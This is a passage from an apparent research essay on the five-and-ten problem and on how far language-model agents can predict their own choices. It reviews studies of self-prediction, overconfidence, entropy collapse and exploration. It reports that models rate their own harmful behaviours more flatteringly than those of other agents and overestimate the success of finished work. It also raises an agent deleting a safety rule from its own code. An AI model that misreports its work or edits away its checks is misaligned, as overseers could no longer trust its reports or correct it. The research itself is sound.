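An agent can also predict a choice from what it knows of its habits. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could describe a newly trained habit. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions where the answer was always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. The examples never used words like "risk". When they asked the model for one word to describe its attitude to risk, it answered "bold" 54% of the time, and most of its other answers were "aggressive" or "reckless". A version trained on the safer options answered "cautious" every time.

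The models could also use this knowledge in other decisions, without being asked to describe themselves. In one test, models were told in the prompt that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, and were then asked what photosynthesis is. The risk-seeking model tended to answer in German.

This matters for the five-and-ten problem because training that gives a model a bad habit might also make it expect to follow that habit. However, the habits in this experiment were very uniform, and the model also attributed them to other people to some extent. When the researchers asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" was, the risk-seeking model tended to say that Lucy was risk-seeking too, though less strongly. They almost eliminated this by adding training examples in which other people made ordinary choices.

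Everyday tendencies are harder for models to predict. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports the largest test of this, with nine evaluations of behaviour such as sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure. Each evaluation has many conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user pushes back. The researchers asked the models to predict their rates, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

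They also put each question in forms that take the model itself out of it. They asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and they tried predicting each model from other models' answers. The average correlations were:

| What the predictor sees | Model asked about itself | Model asked about AI agents in general | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
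| The model's record on other conditions | +0.19 | – | +0.28 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

In the last column, the middle figure comes from a separate model that studied the same record. The other two come from averaging what other models said about themselves. More information improved the predictions, but making the question about the model itself never did. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers with its own behaviour and with that of other models, and found a fit of +0.27 for its own and +0.25 for the others'. The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average of what other models had actually done, which did not involve asking the model anything.

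A null result like this means little if models behave so alike that each has nothing distinctive about itself to predict. That was nearly the case on some tests. For example, differences between models made up only about 4% of the measurable variation in which subjects they found hard. On tests of whether an agent sticks to a policy while using tools, these differences made up as much as 97%, and the models still did not predict themselves well. However, they saw only the opening situation on those tests, so they may have failed because long interactions are hard to forecast. When models predicted their behaviour from the exact questions, their predictions did hold a little information that other models' behaviour did not (a correlation of +0.12 after allowing for the shared part), mostly on sycophancy and demographic bias.

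The twelve entries included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, these larger models described themselves no more accurately than the small ones. The difference was +0.02, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. Reasoning before answering helped two of the three models predict their behaviour from the exact questions, but it helped them about as much when they were asked about AI agents in general.

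The one clear effect of asking about the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviours, models put their own rates 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those of a generic AI agent. In the sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B said that it would never back down on any subject. This matters because an agent with the five-and-ten problem has to predict that it will do the worse thing. A model that expects the best of itself would often fail to predict this, at least when the worse option looks bad to it. The agent that takes the five differs because it believes that it is choosing well.

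### Training a model on its own record

If models don't know their tendencies, developers could try to teach them. Blandfort and Pawar tried this in two ways and got very different results for single answers and for general tendencies.

They first repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four newer models. Accuracy on unfamiliar types of question rose from 46% to 74% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34% to 70% for Qwen3-30B. The other two models reached 65% and 71%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored around 40%. But the training barely improved how accurately the models described their general tendencies. For Llama, the correlation between described and measured rates went from +0.18 to +0.19.

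Training the models on their measured rates of behaviour taught them those rates, but only for the kind of behaviour in the training examples. It also changed the behaviour. After one round of training on how readily it agrees with people, Qwen2.5-72B made predictions that correlated more strongly with its old behaviour (0.95) than with its new behaviour (0.85). A second round would teach it about its behaviour after the first, but might change that behaviour again. The problem was smallest where training changed the behaviour least, as with Gemma-4-31B, which needed little more than one round for its predictions to catch up with its behaviour.

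The researchers' tentative explanation is that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to connect that information to a stated prediction. They suggest that the model can only memorize a rate over many situations as a fact, because the rate isn't present in any single run of the network.

These results weaken premise 1 less than the low correlations suggest. An agent facing two bills needs to predict only one choice, and models learn to predict single choices most easily. But the change in behaviour during training is an obstacle for any agent that keeps learning. The same weights hold its self-model and its habits, so an update to one can make the other out of date.

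### The dispute over privileged access

Much of the debate is about whether a model has *privileged access* to itself, meaning access to information about its own behaviour that others cannot get. Binder and colleagues concluded that models do, because each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model could. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, objected that two models with different training may just be bad at imitating each other. A fair test would compare a model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model.

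"Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language" tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. It compared two measures for pairs of similar sentences: which sentence a model gave the higher probability, and which it said was better English when asked separately. If a model could look inward, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this trend would predict. Even within a single model, answers and probabilities agreed only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

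Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and the models in *Looking Inward* also predicted themselves poorly before such training, so the experiments don't directly contradict each other. But the objection about near-twins also applies to the trained models in *Looking Inward*, because no near-twin was trained to predict them. It applies to *Me, Myself, and π* too. Models there predicted themselves somewhat better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but those other models were not near-twins.

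Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that introspection should mean learning about oneself by a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. They asked four models to write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was high or low. The models mostly answered "high" after a sentence they had been asked to make crazy and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. The models judged their own temperature no better than another model's.

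Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, offers a reading of the dispute that accommodates both sides. On this reading, models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling other models because they can use their own learned concepts, but this doesn't show that they are aware of their own processing. Lindsey would reserve the word "introspection" for access to internal states and call the rest self-modelling. Lindsey tested for such access by inserting the pattern for a concept into a model's activations. The best Claude models noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time.

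The five-and-ten problem needs only self-modelling, because premise 1 requires an accurate prediction, wherever it comes from. Suppose a model has learned that AI assistants nearly always apologize when a user complains. If it also knows that it is an AI assistant, it can predict its own apology as well as anyone else could, before it starts to decide. The sender in Halpern and Moses's example also knew its protocol without any inner access to itself. The objection to premise 1 is therefore the low accuracy of models' self-descriptions, not the finding that they describe AI assistants in general.

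General knowledge does restrict which failures are possible, though. Nearly every AI agent would take the ten, so an agent that predicts itself by type will expect to take the ten, which is harmless. It would expect to take the five only if its type were known for doing so. A failure based on general knowledge would therefore involve a bad habit that many models share, such as giving in to pressure. To predict a bad habit of its own, an agent would need another source of information, and the simplest is a log of its past choices. Blandfort and Pawar note that a system able to look up its own record could make accurate statements about itself without introspection.

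### What the activations contain

A model may carry information about its future actions that it never states. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used probes to look for this information in Llama 3.1-8B. They had the model answer questions by giving an explanation and then a final choice. They recorded activations partway through the network after the model had read each question but before it started writing. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final choice from these activations.

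The probes did better than chance on every dataset, but their accuracy varied a lot. The researchers therefore had each probe give a prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold, set so that its predictions were right about 90% of the time on a separate set of questions. On eight collections of multiple-choice questions, the probes gave predictions for 37% of the questions on average. Across 27 datasets, accepting these predictions and skipping the explanation reduced computation by 65% on average, and overall accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%.

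Probes could also predict whether a model would refuse a request. On a set of harmful and harmless requests, they made confident predictions in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its rules, by 91%.

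For a good share of simple questions, then, the final answer is largely settled before the visible reasoning begins. But the probe may be detecting a state that will cause the answer, which doesn't require the model to have any belief about what it will answer. An engineer can similarly tell from a thermostat's sensor reading whether the heating is about to come on, even though the thermostat has no beliefs. To satisfy premise 1, the model would have to use this information when it works out what would happen if it acted differently, and probes don't test for that.

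The experiments that trained models to predict single answers suggest that a model can learn to turn some of this information into a stated prediction. The probes did worse on questions that led to long outputs, and the trained models similarly failed to predict properties of long outputs. The probes also could not tell when a model would give a wrong answer, since that depends on facts the model lacks.

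### Asking a copy

Software, unlike people, can run a second copy of itself and see what the copy does. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) compared this with asking a model to imagine its own decision. The study used 65 scenarios in which someone makes a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each scenario had eight versions that stated the person's race and gender and one that left both out. The researchers measured how strongly the model leaned towards "yes" on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

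Stating race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 points on average, a nearly fiftyfold change in the odds. The researchers then asked the model what it would have decided had it not known these details. An accurate prediction would have matched the answer it gives when it really doesn't know them, but its predictions were 9.24 points away from that answer on average. For a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, the distance grew from 1.34 to 5.46 points. Even when the conversation included a version of the scenario without the details, and the models were told to consider only that version, the distance was still 7.25 points for GPT-4.1 and 3.81 for Qwen.

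This task is harder than the one premise 1 requires, because the model has to predict how it would behave if its knowledge were different. The result still casts doubt on one defence against the five-and-ten problem, which is to tell a model to ignore what it knows about its coming choice. The model's evaluation may then differ from the one it would have made without that knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy, the prediction problem mostly went away. A copy that has never seen the person's race or gender gives the answer that the model gives without those details, apart from randomness in the output. The models mostly accepted the copy's decision, though they sometimes overrode it. But they often didn't use the tool. When asked what they would have decided without the details, GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. With no instruction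 about bias, they almost never used it. They also made mistakes in preparing the prompt, such as leaving in a "he" or "she" that revealed the person's gender.

Of the four kinds of self-prediction, a copy's reply is potentially the most accurate, and any agent with a tool for calling a copy can get one. An agent could predict its current choice by sending the copy the same prompt and waiting for the reply. The argument about simulating oneself still applies, because the original agent decides after reading the copy's reply, while the copy had no reply to read. If the copy can also call a copy, the chain has to stop somewhere, and the last copy's situation differs slightly from the others'. In practice this may make little difference. If an agent's choice barely depends on whether it has seen a forecast, a copy without the tool will predict that choice almost perfectly.

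### Forecasting long tasks

Agents now work on tasks with dozens or hundreds of steps, and most experiments on such tasks ask them to predict whether they will succeed rather than which actions they will take. An agent could correctly predict every command it will run and still be wrong about whether the result will work. Forecasts of success therefore test the agent's knowledge of both itself and the world, so errors in them count only partly against premise 1.

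Language models make large errors when they predict whether they will succeed at a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. In a second experiment, models received nine job offers in a row, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them. After seeing their own failures, all the models still put their chance of success above one half, though some, including the Claude Sonnet models, became much choosier about which jobs they took.

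Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested longer work, using 100 tasks that each required changes to several files in a large codebase. A second agent built on the same model studied the code, without being able to run or change anything, and estimated the chance that the first agent would succeed. The probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, but it succeeded 22% of the time.

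Getting closer to the outcome did not make the agents' predictions much more accurate. When the agents reviewed finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but the true success rate was 35%. Claude and GPT usually became less confident partway through a task, but their confidence fell about as much on tasks they completed as on tasks they failed. Barkan and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through similar tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tracked three families of uncertainty measures through long research tasks and concluded that early uncertainty cannot predict failure.

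Training can improve a model's predictions of its own behaviour. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. At each step the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it when that confidence matched the outcome. The average gap between its stated confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss of task performance. The trained agent could recognize from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

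So the agent mainly learned which tasks it can't do. If an agent like this could decline tasks, its forecast of success would also help it predict whether it would accept one. Barkan and colleagues found that models accept or decline tasks roughly as they should, given their own estimates of success, so an agent that expects to fail at a task can also expect to decline it.

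## The difference between a confident self-prediction and a certain one

An agent that expects to decline a task still needs to estimate what would happen if it accepted. According to Premise 2, the agent's prediction of its own choice is confident enough to make that estimate unreliable. A language model's raw output probabilities are almost never exactly zero, so the estimate will rarely be an undefined 0/0. The more realistic danger is an estimate that is well defined but badly wrong.

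### Why language models do not divide by zero

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j)/T),

where T is the temperature. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token gets some probability, even if it is only one in a billion. An action that takes several tokens to write gets the product of several positive numbers, which is also positive. The exceptions are practical ones: a computer may round a minute probability down to zero, and developers can block a token outright.

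Probabilities of exactly zero appear in the next step, when software picks a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Truncated sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, such as the top 50, and draws at random from those. Under either method, a model may never take the ten, even though it gave "ten" a probability of 0.001 before this step.

A model can also write a forecast of exactly zero, such as "there is no chance that I will take the ten". It can still write "suppose I take the ten" and continue the text without dividing anything, and it will always produce some continuation. Division by zero occurs only if a designer calculates the estimate from the truncated probabilities, or from a log of past choices in which the ten never appears.

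*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) turns this into a formal requirement. An observer has "imperfect knowledge" of a decision if they give every possible decision a strictly positive probability. The justification is that even someone who has closely inspected a decision-maker can't rule out that it will change slightly before it acts. Theorists of self-predicting agents use a related condition called a grain of uncertainty. Imperfect knowledge guarantees that the estimate exists, but not that it is reasonable.

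### How a small probability misleads

In the cosmic-ray case, the agent undervalues the better action because it expects to take it only if its circuits are damaged. Soares and Fallenstein add that if such an agent learned it was taking that action, it would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, an agent avoids the right-hand path because it would go right only if a cosmic ray had driven it insane. They write that something has gone wrong if this reasoning is itself why the agent always goes left.

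Some numbers show how confident the agent has to be. Suppose it takes the ten on purpose with probability d and gets 10 dollars. It takes the ten by malfunction with probability m = 0.0009 and gets nothing, perhaps because the malfunction also makes it shred the bill. Otherwise it takes the five and gets 5 dollars. If the agent conditions on taking the ten, it expects

10d / (d + m).

This beats 5 only if 10d > 5d + 5m, so d must be greater than m. At the break-even point both are 0.0009, which gives the ten a total probability of 0.0018 and the five 0.9982. The failure therefore begins once the agent is more than 99.82% sure of taking the five.

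| Chance of taking the ten on purpose | Confidence in taking the five | Estimated payoff of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.91% | $9.91 |
| 0.01 | 98.91% | $9.17 |
| 0.0009 | 99.82% | $5.00 |
| 0.0001 | 99.90% | $1.00 |

An agent that intervenes still values the ten at 10 dollars in every row. (Strictly, at 9.99, since a malfunction keeps its usual probability of 0.0009.)

The threshold of 99.82% is specific to these payoffs. If a malfunction costs the agent 1,000 dollars, d has to be 201 times m before the ten looks better, and the agent goes wrong once it is about 82% sure of taking the five. If malfunctions never lead to the ten, the agent can be 99.9999% sure of taking the five and still value the ten correctly. The danger therefore depends on which explanations of the unlikely action remain and how bad the outcome is under each, not on the level of confidence alone.

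Decoding therefore affects how an agent can explain taking the ten when it expected to take the five. An agent that samples its actions at random may take the ten by chance, and it still gets 10 dollars. Greedy decoding and truncation rule out that harmless explanation. An agent that knew it ran under greedy decoding, and that "five" was its most likely output, could explain a ten only by something like a corrupted prompt, a bug in a tool or a hardware fault. Current models may not know this much about themselves, since the models that Song, Lederman and colleagues tested could not even judge their own sampling temperature.

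Average accuracy on a benchmark doesn't measure any of this. Two agents could both give taking the ten a probability of 0.1%, one because it might choose the ten on purpose and the other because it might malfunction. They would get identical scores on any test of self-prediction, but the first values taking the ten at 10 dollars and the second at nothing.

Benchmarks are also too coarse to detect such rare choices. Naphade and colleagues ran each model ten times per dilemma, so the lowest nonzero frequency they could record was 10%, more than fifty times the 0.18% at which the agent above goes wrong. Low average accuracy doesn't rule the problem out either, because a model that predicts itself correctly half the time, as GPT-4o did after training in *Looking Inward*, could still be almost certain in a few cases.

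### How training narrows an agent's choices

Researchers usually measure the spread of a model's choices by their entropy,

H = −Σ p ln p.

Entropy is zero when one choice is certain and 0.69 when two are equally likely. A choice split 99.82% to 0.18% has an entropy of 0.013.

Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, often lowers entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training, describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs become more probable, so the model tries fewer alternatives. In one run, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring. These figures are averages over tokens, many of which are predictable whatever the agent decides, so they don't give the probability of any action. For scale, the same drop in a single two-way choice would reduce the probability of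 the less likely option from about 4.7% to 1.3%.

The loss of entropy seems to accompany overconfidence. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained a small mathematics model on problems with checkable answers. After training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its right and wrong responses, and the gap between the probabilities of the two shrank. Both effects got worse when the researchers changed the training to make entropy fall faster.

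For the five-and-ten problem, the worrying case is a model that becomes predictable because it consistently takes the worse action. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports something close to this. It compared 256 final answers per question from two small models before and after reinforcement learning. The answers became more uniform at every level of difficulty, including on questions that the original model almost never got right. On harder questions, the trained models often settled on a wrong answer. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what comes up often enough during training to earn a reward, so an action that has become rare is hard to bring back.

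Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, directly measured the actions of agents playing a multi-armed bandit, a row of five slot machines with unknown average payoffs, for 300 rounds. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters chose the best machine in 63% of rounds, and it had not abandoned that machine for good by round 150 in any of the 64 games. After reinforcement learning to imitate a standard algorithm, the model chose the best machine in 86% of rounds, but it had abandoned that machine for good by round 150 in 9.4% of games.

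The model's written reasoning shows how this happened. The standard algorithm gives each machine a bonus that grows while the agent isn't playing that machine, so the agent eventually tries every machine again. The trained model mostly used a variant in which the bonus depends only on how often it has played the machine, so a machine it stopped playing never became attractive again. Nothing in the experiment linked the low estimates to self-prediction, so this is an ordinary failure to explore, like that of a diner who avoids a good restaurant. But it does produce the kind of history from which an agent would learn to expect itself to make the worse choice.

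Written reasoning can narrow choices too. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) had versions of one model choose moves in tic-tac-toe and three variants, eight times for each position. Reasoning reduced the variety of moves in 21 of 24 comparisons, and in the other three the moves hardly varied to begin with. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy in only one of the four games, so better play doesn't explain the drop in variety. Sha and colleagues suggest that the model starts with a weak preference and strengthens it each time it writes down a justification. When the model reasoned after supervised training on a single recommended move per position, the entropy of its choices fell close to zero, even though several moves were often equally good.

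Developers can prevent much of this. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses why entropy collapses under one popular training algorithm, GRPO, while two others, DAPO and GSPO, tend to preserve it. Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level by adding a bonus for variety whenever entropy fell too low, and the model did better on a mathematics competition than without the bonus.

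None of these experiments separated deliberate choices from accidents. The distinction matters because training can reduce d, the chance that the agent takes the other option on purpose, but does little about the corrupted inputs and faulty tools that contribute to m. If d falls and m stays the same, the agent moves towards the threshold. A narrower range of actions would make a confident self-prediction accurate, but the agent would still have to make that prediction and use it.

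### Asking copies until little doubt remains

An agent that can run copies of itself has a more direct way to become confident. Running a single copy with the same prompt would be close to conclusive under greedy decoding, but under random sampling that copy's choice is only one draw. Suppose the agent starts with no opinion about how likely it is to take the five, and n copies all take it. By Laplace's rule of succession, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which passes 99.82% after 554 copies. Running that many would take a lot of compute for a long task but little for a one-word choice. Copies could also help the agent avoid the failure. If a few of them take the ten, the agent can read their reasoning to see whether they did it on purpose.

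No finite number of copies can make the agent 100% certain of its choice. If the copies call copies of their own, the chain must end somewhere, so the last copies choose without a forecast. The effect depends on how the agent reacts to forecasts. If it ignores them, every level makes the same choice and the forecast is correct. If it always does the opposite of what it reads, the choices alternate from level to level and every forecast is wrong. If it follows them, it repeats whatever choice the last copy happened to make. So querying copies can make an agent practically certain, but only if learning what they chose doesn't change its own choice. The agent would also have to use the tool, which the models in the self-blinding experiment often failed to do.

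### Keeping an agent unsure of itself

Giving every action some probability is the mildest remedy, but it isn't enough. In the worked example, malfunctions already give taking the ten a positive probability, and those malfunctions cause the problem. Soares and Fallenstein also call it unsatisfactory to make the agent uncertain about its own action.

The agent's doubt about what it will do has to match a real chance of acting differently. A commenter on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by Demski and Garrabrant, proposed an agent that chooses between lotteries, each of which gives at least a tiny chance ε of either bill. Suppose this agent proves that the five pays 5 and the ten pays nothing. It picks the lottery with the smallest chance of the ten and expects 5 − 5ε dollars. But it would actually get 5(1 − ε) + 10ε = 5 + 5ε, so the proof's conclusion would be false and the proof can't be self-fulfilling.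 Garrabrant replied that this is a small amount of exploration, because the agent does sometimes take the ten, and that uncertainty alone would work less well because nothing would justify it.

Epsilon-exploration, the usual form of exploration, makes the agent take each action at random with some small probability. The agent can then explain taking the ten as a harmless random experiment. In the worked example, an agent that takes the ten only as an experiment, 1% of the time, estimates the ten's payoff at $9.17. Garrabrant reports that the two-bill agent from the learning form converges on the ten when exploration is added, apart from occasional experiments.

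This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it can treat exploratory and normal choices of the ten as separate cases, and then it learns nothing about the normal case from exploring.

Exploration can be dangerous for an agent that makes many kinds of decision, because some random actions, such as shutting itself off, are irreversible. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, Garrabrant considers an agent that explores extremely rarely and learns mostly by simulating worlds in which its random numbers came out differently. This works well only if the environment doesn't also learn from those simulated worlds.

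Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection with the example of an agent applying for a job guarding valuables. The interviewer is a superb judge of character or can read the agent's source code. Stealing once as a random experiment might be very profitable, since the interviewer may be unable to predict it or may see no point in punishing a one-off. But an agent that stole habitually would lose the job, so an agent that learns only from its experiments would misjudge the consequences of habitual stealing.

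Garrabrant describes a version with the two bills in which the agent gets the value of the bill it takes, plus a much larger reward if a predictor expects it to take the five. The predictor knows only what the agent knows, so it can't foresee the experiments, and its prediction stays the same whichever bill an experiment selects. The agent therefore learns that the ten always pays more, settles on it, and misses the larger reward. Exploration works in the original problem because each bill is worth the same whether the agent takes it by choice or as an experiment, but it becomes unreliable when other people or agents respond to what they expect the agent to do.

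Logicians call their version of exploration "playing chicken with the universe." Slepnev described it in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), sharing credit for the basic idea with Vladimir Nesov. Before comparing its options, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

This rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent could prove that taking the ten pays nothing. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking the ten pays 10, so it could prove that it does not take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, and its proof system would have proved something false. A sound proof system can't do that, so the spurious proof does not exist. For the class of idealized agents that Benson-Tilsen studied, the only search order that guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are has the same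 effect as this rule.

Benson-Tilsen is still uneasy about the rule, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* objects that proofs about the causes or effects of the agent's choice can also cause problems. For example, an agent might picture a number if and only if it is about to choose that number. A brain scan might let it prove that it will picture a five without first proving that it will take the five. If it took the ten, it would picture only a ten, which contradicts that proof, and from a contradiction it can derive any payoff for the ten.

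An agent that can tell whether any given statement is provable avoids the objection, because "I will not take the ten" follows from the same facts and would trigger the rule. The objection still applies to a real theorem prover, which may prove one consequence of its premises but not another. Garrabrant makes a similar point about a prover that finds "I take the five and 1 + 1 = 2" but never separately proves "I take the five".

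The rule is also hard to carry over to probabilities. If the agent takes any action that has a probability of zero, then in one formal framework the action's probability may only become infinitesimal, and the cosmic-ray case shows that a tiny probability guarantees little. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that a good way to implement exploration is a stronger version of the rule, under which the agent takes a different action if it is too sure of its choice. But then an agent that is rightly sure of taking the ten would sometimes have to take the five.

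## How language-model agents weigh options

An agent needs none of these safeguards if its self-prediction never affects how it values its options. According to Premise 3, it does affect them, because the agent evaluates each option by conditioning on its own action within the same model that predicts that action. Whether this is true depends on how the agent chooses. A language-model agent can output an action straight from its training, generate the action that would go with a desired result, simulate what would follow each action, or compare its options in writing. Many agents mix these methods, for example by reasoning in writing about a plan and then carrying out the steps without further comparison.

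### Acting without comparing

A trained policy turns a situation directly into probabilities for actions. The probability it gives "ten" is how likely the model is to take the ten, and the policy can compute this without estimating the outcome of taking it. When the policy makes no such estimate, there is nothing for a self-prediction to distort, so premise 3 fails.

Reinforcement learning does use estimates, since it compares the reward an action earned with the expected reward. But Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Shaking the foundations* that reinforcement learning researchers keep the agent outside the probabilistic model. An action is just a label that selects a distribution over results. The labels "five" and "ten" each have their own distribution, and neither distribution depends on how likely the agent is to choose that label, so choosing an action amounts to an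 intervention. Such an agent can still get stuck on the five if it stops trying the ten, but only for lack of data, like the diner.

However, a network may compare options internally before it writes anything, and its output would look the same either way. The probes described earlier showed that a model's answer is often largely settled before its visible reasoning begins, but they did not show how the model reached that answer.

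### Taking one's own choice as evidence

Language models are first trained to predict text that others wrote, and a predictor's probabilistic model includes its own actions. Ortega and colleagues use a small example, the prize-or-frog problem, to show what can go wrong when such a model starts to act.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert is told which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The opened box contains the prize in every record, so the model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize.

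Now the model has to choose a box itself. The expert opened each box half the time, so the model picks each with probability ½. Suppose it picks box 1. It then predicts what comes next as if the expert had picked box 1, so it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize. The true probability is ½, because the model's choice did not depend on where the prize was.

Write θ for the location of the prize and a for the chosen box. Conditioning on the choice gives

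Pr(prize | a) = Σ Pr(prize | θ, a) Pr(θ | a) = 1,

where the sum runs over the two locations. The mistake is in the last factor, Pr(θ | a), which treats the choice as a sign of where the prize is. That was right for the expert, whose choice depended on the location. Intervention, written do(a), cuts the arrow from the location to the choice and leaves the location's probability as it was:

Pr(prize | do(a)) = Σ Pr(prize | θ, a) Pr(θ) = ½.

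Ortega and colleagues call the error a self-delusion. It reverses the five-and-ten error, because the model overvalues the action it takes, while the five-and-ten agent undervalues the action it doesn't take. It can lead to a bad choice just as easily. If the prize is worth a dollar and someone offers the model 80 cents to leave both boxes shut, the model will turn down the 80 cents for a gamble worth 50 cents. Unlike an undervalued ten, though, this mistake becomes apparent as soon as the model opens the box.

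The two errors also differ in that taking the ten in the cosmic-ray case really would be evidence of a fault, while the model's choice in the prize-or-frog problem isn't evidence of anything. Treating the choice as an intervention gives the right answer in both cases.

### How an overestimate becomes an underestimate

When an agent faces the same choice repeatedly, overvaluing one action can lead it to undervalue another. Ortega and colleagues built a model that imitates a slightly unreliable expert playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The model does not know which machine is best.

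One play changes the odds that the machine just played, rather than any other given machine, is the best one. If the play counts as the expert's choice, it multiplies these odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies them by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a failure to pay divides them by 3.

| | The machine pays | The machine doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Model conditions on its own play | odds × 18 | odds × 2 |
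| Model treats its play as an intervention | odds × 3 | odds ÷ 3 |

A model that conditions on its own plays becomes more confident in a machine even when the machine pays nothing, and more experience makes this worse. In two of three sample runs of twenty rounds, the conditioning model settled mostly on a machine that wasn't the best. In all three runs with intervention, the model ended up playing mostly the best machine.

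Once the conditioning model is nearly certain that a bad machine is the best, it estimates that the truly best machine has only about a 25% chance of paying out, when the real figure is 75%. The low estimate persists because the model hardly ever plays that machine. This is a spurious counterfactual produced by the model's own actions. Unlike in the five-and-ten problem, the error comes from misreading actions the model has already taken and involves no prediction of its next one.

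### When the delusion arises and what removes it

Intervention requires knowing what causes what. If the model chose first and someone then put the prize in the chosen box, the model would be right to be certain, and intervention would give the same answer. The records of choices and results would be identical in both cases.

Ortega and colleagues describe a way to train a model to treat its actions as interventions. At each step, the model predicts what an expert would do and acts on that prediction. The expert, who can see the hidden fact, then reveals what they would have done, and training corrects the prediction. This method needs an expert to be available during training. With only recorded demonstrations, the training fails as soon as the model does something different from the recorded expert, because the record doesn't contain what would have followed.

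The delusion does not arise when nothing relevant is hidden. If the boxes were glass, the prize would be visible to the model, its choice would add no information, and conditioning and intervention would give the same result. The same is true of two bills in plain view, unless the model also assigns some probability to a hidden fault in itself. The harder cases are those in which people acted on reasons that don't appear in the text they left behind, and a language model's training data contains many such cases.

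Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested further training on the model's own actions and their results, a remedy that needs no expert. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to open a padlock with 15 switches using the play of experts who knew the code. Ten digits of the code were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts never wrongly flipped a switch for those five digits, so the model learned to expect that any switch it flipped was now right. Further training on its own games cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model became better at predicting how its own guesses turn out, but it opened the lock about as often as before (17% of the time, up from 16%).

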